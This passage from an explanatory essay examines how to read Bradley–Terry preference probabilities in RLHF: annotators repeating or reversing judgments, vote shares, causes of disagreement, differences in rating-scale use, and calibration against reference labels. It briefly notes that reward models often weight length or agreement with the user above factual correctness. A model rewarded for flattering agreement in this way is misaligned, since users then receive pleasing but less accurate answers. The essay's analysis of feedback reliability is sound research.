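These numbers don't fit a pure population-share reading, in which every person repeats their earlier answer. Under the choice-propensity reading, people should waver more between options they find nearly equal, and the first two rows show that pattern. But the gap between those rows is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could have produced it. The overall rate has a standard error of at least 5 points, so it is consistent with choice probabilities from about 0.69 to 0.88. The real range is probably wider because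 the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

Ties could affect the estimate more. The 29 "slightly" and 46 "much" answers account for all 75 comparisons, so the table contains no first-session ties. Someone could still answer "about the same" the second time, and the rule would count that as a mismatch. In the main study, 148 of the 821 retained judgments (18%) were ties. If the repeat answers included ties at that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches would be ties and about ten would be reversals. Agreement among the remaining pairs would then be 83%, and the implied choice probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. The paper doesn't separate ties from reversals or report swapping the left and right positions.

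Even without ties, 68% agreement could mean that people picked one response 80% of the time on each pair, or that they had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Two answers per person can't distinguish these explanations, and a third or fourth would hardly help.

The researchers used the agreement rate as a standard for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of "much better" choices, close to the 73.9% that people repeated. But both answers in a repeated judgment can vary, while a model that always predicted the response each person tends to favor would add no variation of its own. If everyone is equally inconsistent, such a model would predict about 85% of single answers. If each person either always gives the same answer or guesses at random, it would predict 73.9%. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between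 these figures, and a model at 72.8% may be near the limit or well below it.

Each participant judged answers to their own queries, which makes the judgments realistic. But no two people judged the same pair, so we can't compare within-person and between-person agreement on the same pairs. That comparison would show how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. For each participant, the researchers had also picked the 15 pairs out of 100 that ranked highest for substantial differences due to the personal information. People might change their judgments more often on ordinary pairs with smaller differences.

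### Rating how alike two responses are

Repeated judgments were much steadier in another study, which asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with left and right reversed and at least 12 other items in between. The second rating matched the first in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. Every second rating was within one point of the first.

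We can't compare "within one point" directly with the 68% above, because a one-point change on the five-point preference scale, such as from "A slightly better" to "about the same", counts as a mismatch in the memory study. Qiu and colleagues also told annotators to judge only how alike the responses were, not which was better. Two loan answers can be obviously different, with one advising an open talk and the other a hint, and still leave a reader torn between them. That reader could easily repeat a similarity rating of 2 but would have trouble repeating the choice. The annotators also repeated their ratings within minutes or a single sitting instead of days later, so memory may have helped.

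In this study, unlike the memory study, several people rated the same pairs. Two different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other in 78.1% of comparisons, whereas annotators always came within one point of their own earlier rating. The comparison is rough because there were so few repeats, but it suggests lasting differences between people in how they judge similarity or use the scale. It does not show how stable their preferences are.

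### Inconsistent ratings in two larger datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find similar ones that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

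A careful annotator may have good reason to rate two prompts differently when they are similar but not identical. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent in meaning, are a better test of consistency. On these, 70.8% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, while 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

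PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these, selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. These cases can illustrate why ratings change, but because of how they were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often. One annotator scored a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

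To see whether instability affects pooled judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators by how inconsistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that averaging would not cancel out the inconsistency, because it is not symmetric noise.

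The finding by Ghafouri and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that more votes will remove the problem, but it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to differ from their own earlier ratings, so the scale may produce some of the link between consistency and severity. The excluded annotators may also hold more permissive views, in which case filtering changes whose opinions count as well as how reliable the ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

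### Weak, constructed and absent preferences

A person may answer the same question differently on another occasion because their preference is weak, because they form it while answering, or because they have none. A weak preference persists between occasions but is too slight to settle every choice. People who form a preference while answering had no settled view and reach one from whatever considerations come to mind. The result can depend heavily on wording. For example, psychologists have shown that people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same.

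Survey researchers call the third case, an answer from someone without an opinion, a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues at one time had little relation to their answers at another. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey results can change greatly when people are allowed to say "I don't know".

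Repeated judgments can help separate these cases if researchers vary how they ask. In the table below, the first annotator has a weak preference for A, the candid loan answer, and picks it 75% of the time. The second picks A when the question mentions the money first and B when it mentions the friendship first. The last two have no preference; one guesses, and the other always picks the response on the left.

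| Annotator | Match when nothing changes | Match when left and right swap | Match when the question mentions the other topic first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for A | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Preference constructed from the wording | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No preference, guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, always picks the left | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A plain repeat would make the second and fourth annotators look firm. Telling the first from the third would take many repeats, since their match rates are only 12.5 points apart. Repeats also can't show that two people understand "helpful" differently, because each can apply their own interpretation consistently.

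A defender of random utility can reply that the model's random term already covers all of this, because the choice probability is an average over occasions, whatever makes them differ. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this reply and think it is often right for constructed preferences when the person is weighing legitimate considerations. They reject it where the person has no preference, and where answers follow features that a model should not learn, such as the order of presentation. They respond the same way to proposals for noise models with separate parameters for each annotator. Such models may fit the variation, but its different causes call for different remedies, such as excluding a guess, rewording a question or keeping a weak preference.

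I think the reply's success depends on which occasions go into the average.

Users describe their problems in different ways, so a probability averaged over wordings gives some information about how a person would respond to real conversations. But a habit of picking the response on the left doesn't matter when a user receives only one answer. A report of a choice propensity should therefore state which occasions it covers, much as a report of a population share should state the population.

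Wu offers different evidence that annotators' preferences may be less settled than their answers suggest. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

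These people chose only once, so the 91% does not measure how often preferences changed. The explanation page showed only one response and no left or right label, and participants may have forgotten which text they had picked. Some who reported nothing still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a stable preference. Wu also cites earlier work in which swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices, so asking for reasons between two showings in a repeat study could change the preference that the second showing is supposed to measure.

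### Annotation practices

The choice-propensity reading is a reason to ask annotators some questions twice, which need not cost much. A developer with 10,000 comparisons could repeat 500 of them and estimate an agreement rate near 68% to within about two points. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating small sets of items, in response to the objection that full testing is too expensive. Annotators should also be able to report that they have no view. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data.

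The reading also supports estimating a separate error rate for each person in place of a shared 10%. If annotator i answers at random with probability c(i), the formula becomes

P(A chosen by i) = (1 − c(i)) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + c(i) / 2.

On a pair with an obvious winner, an annotator who answers at random 10% of the time gives matching answers 90.5% of the time, and one who answers at random 40% of the time does so 68% of the time. On a close pair, low agreement could also come from a small reward difference, so developers need obvious pairs to estimate how often an annotator answers at random. Qiu and colleagues tested annotators with two identical responses, which received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. Developers can't easily guess these rates from who the annotators are, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables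 explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Once developers have measured the rates, they can use them in training losses that correct for noise.

If a preference probability describes how often one person would repeat a choice, slight preferences are worth keeping in the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" pairs for its model because people repeated their other judgments less reliably. That makes sense for a test set with clear answers. But if people who judge the same pair repeatedly choose one response about 70% of the time, their inconsistency is evidence that the two responses are close in value, and a model that never sees such pairs has less evidence from which to learn this.

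Combining a person's repeated answers into a single winner is appropriate only if the variation is error. Suppose someone has a lasting preference for A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time. The majority of three independent answers is then A with probability 0.896, and the majority of five with probability 0.942. If the person was guessing, the majority of three answers is still a guess. If the person actually favors candor on some days and caution on others, a single winner discards the variation that the choice-propensity reading describes, so the developer should store the fraction of answers that chose A as a soft label.

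## Many people judging the same pair

When ten people judge the same pair, their votes show how the group divides. Measuring how much one person wavers requires asking that person again. If six of the ten annotators choose A, the candid answer to the loan question, A's vote share is 0.6. On the population-share reading, this share estimates the fraction of a larger group that prefers A. The quality of the estimate depends on how many annotators voted, how researchers chose them and what question they answered.

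### What a vote share estimates

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of a group that prefers A. If six of the ten votes are for A, Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.83 for that share. A majority of the group could well prefer B. The interval is 0.41 to 0.77 for 15 votes out of 25, and 0.50 to 0.69 for 60 out of 100.

Researchers who collect several votes per pair often stop at three, four or five. If 60% of people prefer A, four annotators split two against two 35% of the time, and most of them choose B 18% of the time. Even if 90% of people prefer A, at least one of the four chooses B 34% of the time. Researchers therefore learn little about a pair from a single split among four annotators, although they can measure the rate of splits across thousands of pairs quite precisely.

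More comparisons from the same few people do not make those people a better sample of the wider population. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's HH dataset as having 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. Suppose 60% of those annotators always favor candid advice. As an estimate for the wider population, that share has a standard error of at least 4.6 percentage points, and having each annotator judge a million more pairs would not reduce it.

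The share can also depend on the question people are asked. In the memory study, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. The annotators of HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, scored each response for helpfulness. The same people could produce different shares on these two questions, because someone could consider the candid answer more helpful and still prefer to receive the gentle one.

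A vote share also compares only the responses on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who wants a reply that affirms their faith. If both replies are secular, the votes don't measure how many people wanted a religious one. The researchers sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 language models, and on average only 15% of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

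### How often annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could choose either response or a tie and say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored both responses from 1 to 5. The paper treats a one-point difference between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

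"Diverging Preferences" counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Under a stricter definition, in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the figures were 11% and 15%. Which dataset has more disagreement therefore depends on the definition, and none of these figures is a general rate of human disagreement. HelpSteer2's original release had only about 10,000 pairs because its developers had removed those with high disagreement.

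Newer datasets have more votes per pair. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time. People often disagreed, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. It records which annotator made each choice, and for each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of four responses. PRISM also identifies its 1,500 participants, but each of them had their own conversations with the chatbots, so it can't be used to measure how often people disagree about the same pair.

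### One share with several causes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagreed. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list ten causes in four classes. Three of them then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
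| Task underspecification | The prompt has more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
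| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or degenerate output | 14% | 24% |

With samples this small, each percentage could easily be off by several points. The larger differences in the refusal rows are probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which give annotators more refusals to disagree about.

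The error class concerns mistakes in the responses. Annotators may split because one notices a false claim that another misses, or because both notice it but disagree about how much it matters. The first case involves a mistaken vote, but the second may not.

All these causes can contribute to a single vote share. Suppose the hint answer, B, also wrongly says there is no time limit for claiming a debt, and 40 of 100 annotators choose it. Of those 40, 15 think the user mainly wants to save the friendship, ten miss the false claim and would otherwise have chosen A, and 15 understand the question, notice the error and still prefer the gentler advice. A's share might have been 75% if the user had said that the money mattered most, 70% if someone had pointed out the error, and 85% with both changes. The original 60% still correctly describes how these people voted, but only 15 of the 40 votes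 for B reflect a difference in taste that would remain if the question were clearer and the annotators better informed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their labels support the narrower claim that most split pairs have a feature on which reasonable people could differ. They inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, but an annotator who voted for the shorter response may have had a reason other than length, or no reason. Annotators' own explanations would help identify the causes, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of its comparisons.

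### Bradley–Terry models on split pairs

If a reward model's preference probability matched the share of people who prefer a response, it would be near 0.5 when people are evenly divided and near 0 or 1 when nearly everyone agrees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models distinguish these cases. For each dataset, they trained two Bradley–Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on majority labels and the other on every annotator's vote, and tested both on 500 held-out pairs.

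On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79. Training on every vote reduced this to 0.67. But the average also fell, from 0.66 to 0.58, on pairs that annotators agreed were ties, so the extra votes moved the model's probabilities toward 0.5 in general without helping it identify contested pairs.

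The researchers then tested how well closeness to 0.5 detects split pairs, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair gets a probability closer to 0.5 than a randomly chosen pair without such a split. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, and the other version scored 0.458 and 0.482. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

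These results are evidence against reading an actual model's 0.6 as the share of people who prefer one response in that particular pair. The population share could still be the target of the training loss, since preference probabilities approach vote fractions only with enough data and a flexible enough network. A model can predict the right share on average over many pairs and still be almost useless for identifying which pairs divide people. Even in a perfect model, a score difference near zero could mean either that everyone finds the responses equally good or that half the people strongly prefer each.

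Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These cut points fix the scale, much like the thresholds that Fang and colleagues use. The model picked the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models. Its AUROC for telling split pairs from agreed ones was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, so it would still often mistake a split pair for an agreed one.

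Jiang and colleagues report that reward models also correlate less well with average human judgments on pairs where annotators disagree. We should expect part of that drop because of how they selected the pairs. When votes are evenly divided, the average preference is always near zero, so it varies little from pair to pair, and a model would show a lower correlation even if its errors were no larger than usual.

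### Which population

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of responses to prompts on general knowledge, reasoning, tables and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated employees who had been through several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first response was better, the same or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5% (about nine pairs). On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other saw no difference.

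When the researchers considered only better-or-worse judgments, consistency rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% were presumably pairs that one of the groups called equal. Opposite verdicts were rare, and most of the disagreement was over whether there was a difference.

If the aim is to describe what people prefer, the trained employees and the public are two populations, each with its own share, and neither corrects the other. This population-share reading fits questions of taste more naturally than mathematics questions, where the employees may have found an error that the public missed.

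A larger comparison uses MultiPref, where two of the four annotators for each pair were crowd workers and two were experts who had passed a screening. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two annotators within each group agreed. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower limit because pairs on which both groups agree internally are likely to be easier than average. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on half the pairs.

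This doesn't yet show that experts and crowd workers have different preferences. Suppose all four annotators come from one population in which, for every pair, 82% of people prefer the same response. If we split the four into two groups of two and keep only the pairs where the members of each group agree with each other, the groups will pick opposite winners in about 9% of those pairs by chance. Shuffling the "expert" and "crowd" labels within each pair and counting the reversals again would give a better baseline.

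Jha also found that three language models acting as judges each agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is further evidence that the two groups differ, because shuffled groups would not show such a consistent gap. Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation because the gap was smallest for the judges whose answers were most consistent, and the cause remains unknown.

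When groups have different preferences, the pooled share depends on the proportion of people from each group. If 70% of experts and 50% of the public prefer A, a dataset with equal numbers of each gives 60%. If one in twenty of a product's users is an expert, the share among those users is 51%. Two of MultiPref's four votes come from crowd workers and two from screened experts, a mix that is unlikely to match the users of any product.

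Evidence is mixed on whether demographic groups capture most of the differences between people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 votes, ten for each scenario, on which of two actions was preferable. People in every demographic group chose actions that expressed a given trait about equally often. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics helped to predict ratings of toxicity and politeness, but were of little help in predicting ratings in a safety dataset with 123 judgments per item. Balancing a sample by age and gender is a sensible precaution, but two samples with the same demographics could still split differently on the same pair.

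### People who use the same scale differently

Some apparent disagreement comes from how people use numbers. One annotator may rarely give a score below 60 out of 100, while another rarely goes above it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that rater j gives a response as

score = a(j) × r + b(j) + noise,

where r is the reward model's score for the response. The slope a(j) is the number of points by which the rater's score rises when r rises by one, and the offset b(j) is the rater's baseline.

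Many raters give too few scores for a reliable estimate of their slope and offset, so Raj moves each estimate toward the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is t² / (t² + V), where t² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If t² and V are equal, the weight is one half, so a rater with an estimated slope of 20 in a population that averages 10 gets a slope of 15. A rater with more data has a smaller V, so their own estimate gets more weight.

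Correcting for each participant's slope and offset reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58%, for 1,394 PRISM participants, compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting slopes alone by only 0.74%. The accuracy of predicted choices between two responses stayed at 68.3%. It could not change, because under this model the difference between rater j's scores for A and B is a(j) × (r(A) − r(B)) plus noise, where a(j) is the rater's slope. The offset cancels, and a positive slope changes the size of the difference but not which response is ahead.

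A direct comparison therefore already removes most of what Raj corrects. If every annotator scores both responses and we count only who scored A higher, habits of scale use barely affect the vote share. They matter much more if one group scores A and another scores B, because a lenient group could make the worse response look better. These habits also affect measures of preference strength, since a HelpSteer2 annotator who uses the whole scale will reach the two-point threshold for a significant preference more often than one who stays near the middle, even if their preferences are equally strong.

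Raj found that demographics did not explain these habits well. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable link to raters' offsets, and it accounted for less than 2% of their variation.

### Would each person vote the same way again?

A split vote shows lasting differences between people only if each person would vote the same way again, and none of the split rates above can establish that. Suppose that on each MultiPref pair, all annotators favor the same response but each picks it only 88% of the time. At least one of four annotators would then pick the other response on about 40% of pairs, close to the 39% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. A population in which 88% of people always choose one response and 12% always choose the other would produce the same figure. The calculation ignores ties, but including them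 would not show which explanation is right. Repeated judgments, such as those in the memory study, suggest that people do sometimes change their choice.

The same problem affects a large survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran separately from Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four responses to express opposite values or a balance between them. They scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on one of two value dimensions, such as traditional versus secular, and averaged each person's scores. The averages clustered around the middle, but many people were well to either side.

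Some of that spread is chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. If nobody had lasting values and everyone picked at random among the three selected responses, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread is real, because people with lasting values should score similarly on both.

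Researchers can run such checks without repeating any pairs if they have records of who voted. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Researchers could compute how often each person chose the longest response in one half of their comparisons and test whether this predicts how often they did so in the other half. Raj ran a similar test on scale use, fitting slopes and offsets to earlier ratings and using them to predict later ones. The error still fell by 7.55%. People's habits with the scale therefore persist to some extent, but this doesn't show that they would repeat their choice on a close pair.

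A Bradley–Terry probability can still describe a share of people even if their choices waver. 60% of a population might choose A if asked today, even if half of them would answer differently next week. But the 40% who chose B could not then be treated as a fixed group who would be better served by a different answer. A developer needs only the overall share to predict a survey, but needs stable groups to personalize answers.

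### Data practices

Reading the probability as a share of people is a reason to collect several votes on at least some pairs. One vote on each of many pairs can be enough to train a model on average shares, but it can't show whether the model recognizes contested pairs. Collecting 25 votes on each of 200 held-out pairs would take 5,000 votes and estimate each share with a standard error of about ten percentage points. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains on vote fractions, needed at least two judgments per response and found that many open datasets lacked them. For some of its data, it used the choices of different reward models as votes. Those fractions measure agreement among models and may not match the shares in any human population.

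Interpreting the probability as a share of people also supports keeping the split pairs and the individual votes. Suppose developers collect four votes per pair and keep only the unanimous pairs. Where 60% of people prefer A, 84% of the remaining labels favor A, so a model trained on them learns the wrong share. Storing only the majority's choice causes a similar distortion, which grows with the number of voters. The majority favors A 65% of the time with three voters and about 85% with 25. Majority labels can still be useful for a different purpose, as evidence about which response is correct.

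Annotator identities should stay attached to the votes, under a pseudonym if necessary. Without them, researchers can't check whether people are consistent across pairs, correct for how each person uses the rating scale, or tell how many people produced a large set of comparisons. The record should also describe the annotator population, including how the developer recruited them, in which countries and languages, and what training and instructions they received. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for example, call the subsets of their dataset that match on age, gender and ethnicity "balanced", and reserve "representative" for the survey, which also matched on education and region.

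A developer who keeps a split pair can still treat its votes differently, depending on why the annotators disagreed. If they read an ambiguous prompt in two ways, the developer can rewrite it and collect new votes, storing the old ones with the old wording. If some annotators missed a false claim, the developer can add a note about it to the pair and collect a second round of votes to see how many people change their minds.

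## Confidence that one response is better: known answers and model uncertainty

Asking annotators to vote again after pointing out a false claim makes sense only if some of their first votes were mistakes. The confidence reading also assumes that votes can be mistaken, so it needs a standard of "better" that does not depend on the vote we are interpreting. Without one, A is better simply because six of ten annotators chose it, and there is no uncertainty about which response is better.

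### What counts as better

When a question has a known answer, researchers can give annotators that answer to judge against. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer while comparing pairs of anonymous responses. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. They could also declare a tie, or say that both responses were bad or impossible to judge. If two annotators following these rules disagree about which response is correct, at least one of them is wrong.

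For the loan question, researchers could ask users three months later whether the friend had repaid them and whether the two were still on good terms, or use the fully informed evaluation that *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proposes. Both standards take a lot of work to apply, but a quick vote can be wrong according to either one.

A developer may instead define the better answer as the one that most users prefer. Confidence is then about a population share, and the votes are a sample from that population. If every possible population share was equally likely beforehand, a vote share of 0.6 for A makes it 73% likely that most users prefer A when there are 10 votes, and 98% likely when there are 100.

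### From votes to confidence

Suppose that each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that A and B started out equally likely to be better. Six of ten annotators then choose A. If A is better, a particular sequence of these votes has probability 0.7^6 × 0.3^4. If B is better, the same sequence has probability 0.3^6 × 0.7^4. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of A are the ratio of the two:

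odds = (0.7 / 0.3)^(6 − 4) = 5.44, so confidence in A = 5.44 / 6.44 = 0.845.

As in the earlier example with less accurate annotators, only the surplus of votes matters, so 60 votes out of 100 give odds of about 23 million to one. Confidence can also be lower than the share of votes. One vote from an annotator who is right 60% of the time is a share of 100% but justifies a confidence of only 60%.

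Odds of 23 million to one should make us doubt the assumptions. If every annotator had a 70% chance of being right about this pair, the share for A would settle near 70% or 30% as votes accumulated. A share that stays at 60% means annotators are right about this pair 60% of the time if A is better, and 40% of the time if B is better. We can't work out which response is better from the annotators' average accuracy on other pairs.

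A simple model shows how shared errors limit confidence. On 90% of pairs, each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, as before. On the other 10%, something misleading, such as a polished but false answer, lowers that rate to 30% for every annotator. Nobody knows in advance which pairs are misleading.

| Votes for A and B | Share for A | Confidence in A if errors are independent | Confidence in A if one pair in ten is misleading |
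|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.845 | 0.78 |
| 60–40 | 0.60 | Above 0.999 | 0.90 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.90, however many votes we collect. A large majority for A shows that annotators lean toward A, but they lean toward the worse answer on one pair in ten.

Annotators seem to share such errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable judgments to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, and notes that reward models often weight length or agreement with the user more than factual correctness. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how closely each annotator's feedback is expected to match their true values. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factuality than existing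 methods did.

Style can also influence a vote when two responses are about equally accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with human and AI annotations when judging them sentence by sentence. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's. Among participants with a preference, 65% therefore chose the AI's, but that figure would be a poor estimate of the probability that the AI's annotations were more accurate.

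Votes by language models have the same weakness. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, all 16 responses were wrong, so no weighting of the votes could have recovered the right answer.

### Vote shares and reference labels

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a vote share is calibrated as the probability that an answer is correct. It compares vote shares with reference labels in 39 human-annotated datasets, with tasks that include labeling images, sentiment and toxic comments. Suppose 60% of voters choose the most popular option on each of 20 questions. If vote shares are calibrated, that option is correct on 12 of the 20.

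The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the fraction correct across groups of questions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of questions in each group. For plain vote shares, it averaged 12.0 percentage points across the datasets. The shares were generally too low, meaning that the majority of people were right more often than their share of the vote would suggest.

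The researchers also tested Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each annotator's error rates together with the correct answers, then combines the votes by Bayes' rule. It was overconfident instead, with an average error of 13.6 points. Shared errors could explain this, because Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. Poor estimates of individual error rates could also contribute. Two other model-based methods were also overconfident, with errors of 12.5 and 13.7 points.

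Singer and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities if its assumptions about the annotators are true. They also prove that vote shares in a growing crowd can become calibrated only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%. For example, suppose everyone is right 70% of the time and errors are independent. With thousands of voters, the correct answer gets about 70% of the votes on every question. The majority is almost always right, but the correct answer's vote share, read as a probability, is still only 0.7. Weighting the voters differently doesn't help unless the weighted accuracy approaches 100%.

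The theorem assumes that annotators err independently and that the vote share settles at the same value on every question with the same correct answer. Real questions differ in difficulty, and some mislead most annotators. If 60% of annotators choose the most popular answer on each of many questions, and enough of those questions are misleading, that answer could be right on exactly 60% of them. The vote share would then be calibrated even though the crowd is often wrong.

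In one of the study's comparisons, annotators judged whether the second text in each of 800 pairs followed from the first. With ten human judgments per pair, the calibration error was 16.9 points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. When eleven language models judged the same pairs, the error fell below 2 points for vote shares but rose to about 9 for Dawid–Skene. We would expect this pattern if the language models shared more errors than the people did, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

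Known answers can also help correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the same power, chosen using questions with reference labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It reduced Dawid–Skene's error from 13.6 to 5.9 points, but reduced the error of vote shares only from 12.0 to 10.6. It cannot change a share of 100%, so a unanimous vote by three people still gives a probability of 1. Singer and colleagues reduced the error of vote shares to 8.5 points by averaging them with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling. In the six large datasets with at least ten annotations per item on average, the same procedure reduced the error from 12.3 to 1.9 points.

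Most of these are classification tasks, where annotators choose from a fixed set of labels. None of the results show how often a 60% majority picks the better of two chatbot responses. To find out, researchers would need many votes on pairs where an independent check establishes which response is better.

### From a preference probability to confidence

Suppose a reward model treats thousands of loan questions alike, and its preference probability for the candid answer has settled at 0.6. If annotators are right with probability a, and candor is better on a fraction f of these questions, then

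f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a) = 0.6.

A preference probability of 0.6 can correspond to different levels of confidence, f, depending on how accurate the annotators are. If they are always right, f is 0.6. If they are right 70% of the time, f is 0.75, and if they are right 60% of the time, f is 1. Estimating their accuracy requires reference labels, and any error in the estimate carries over to f.

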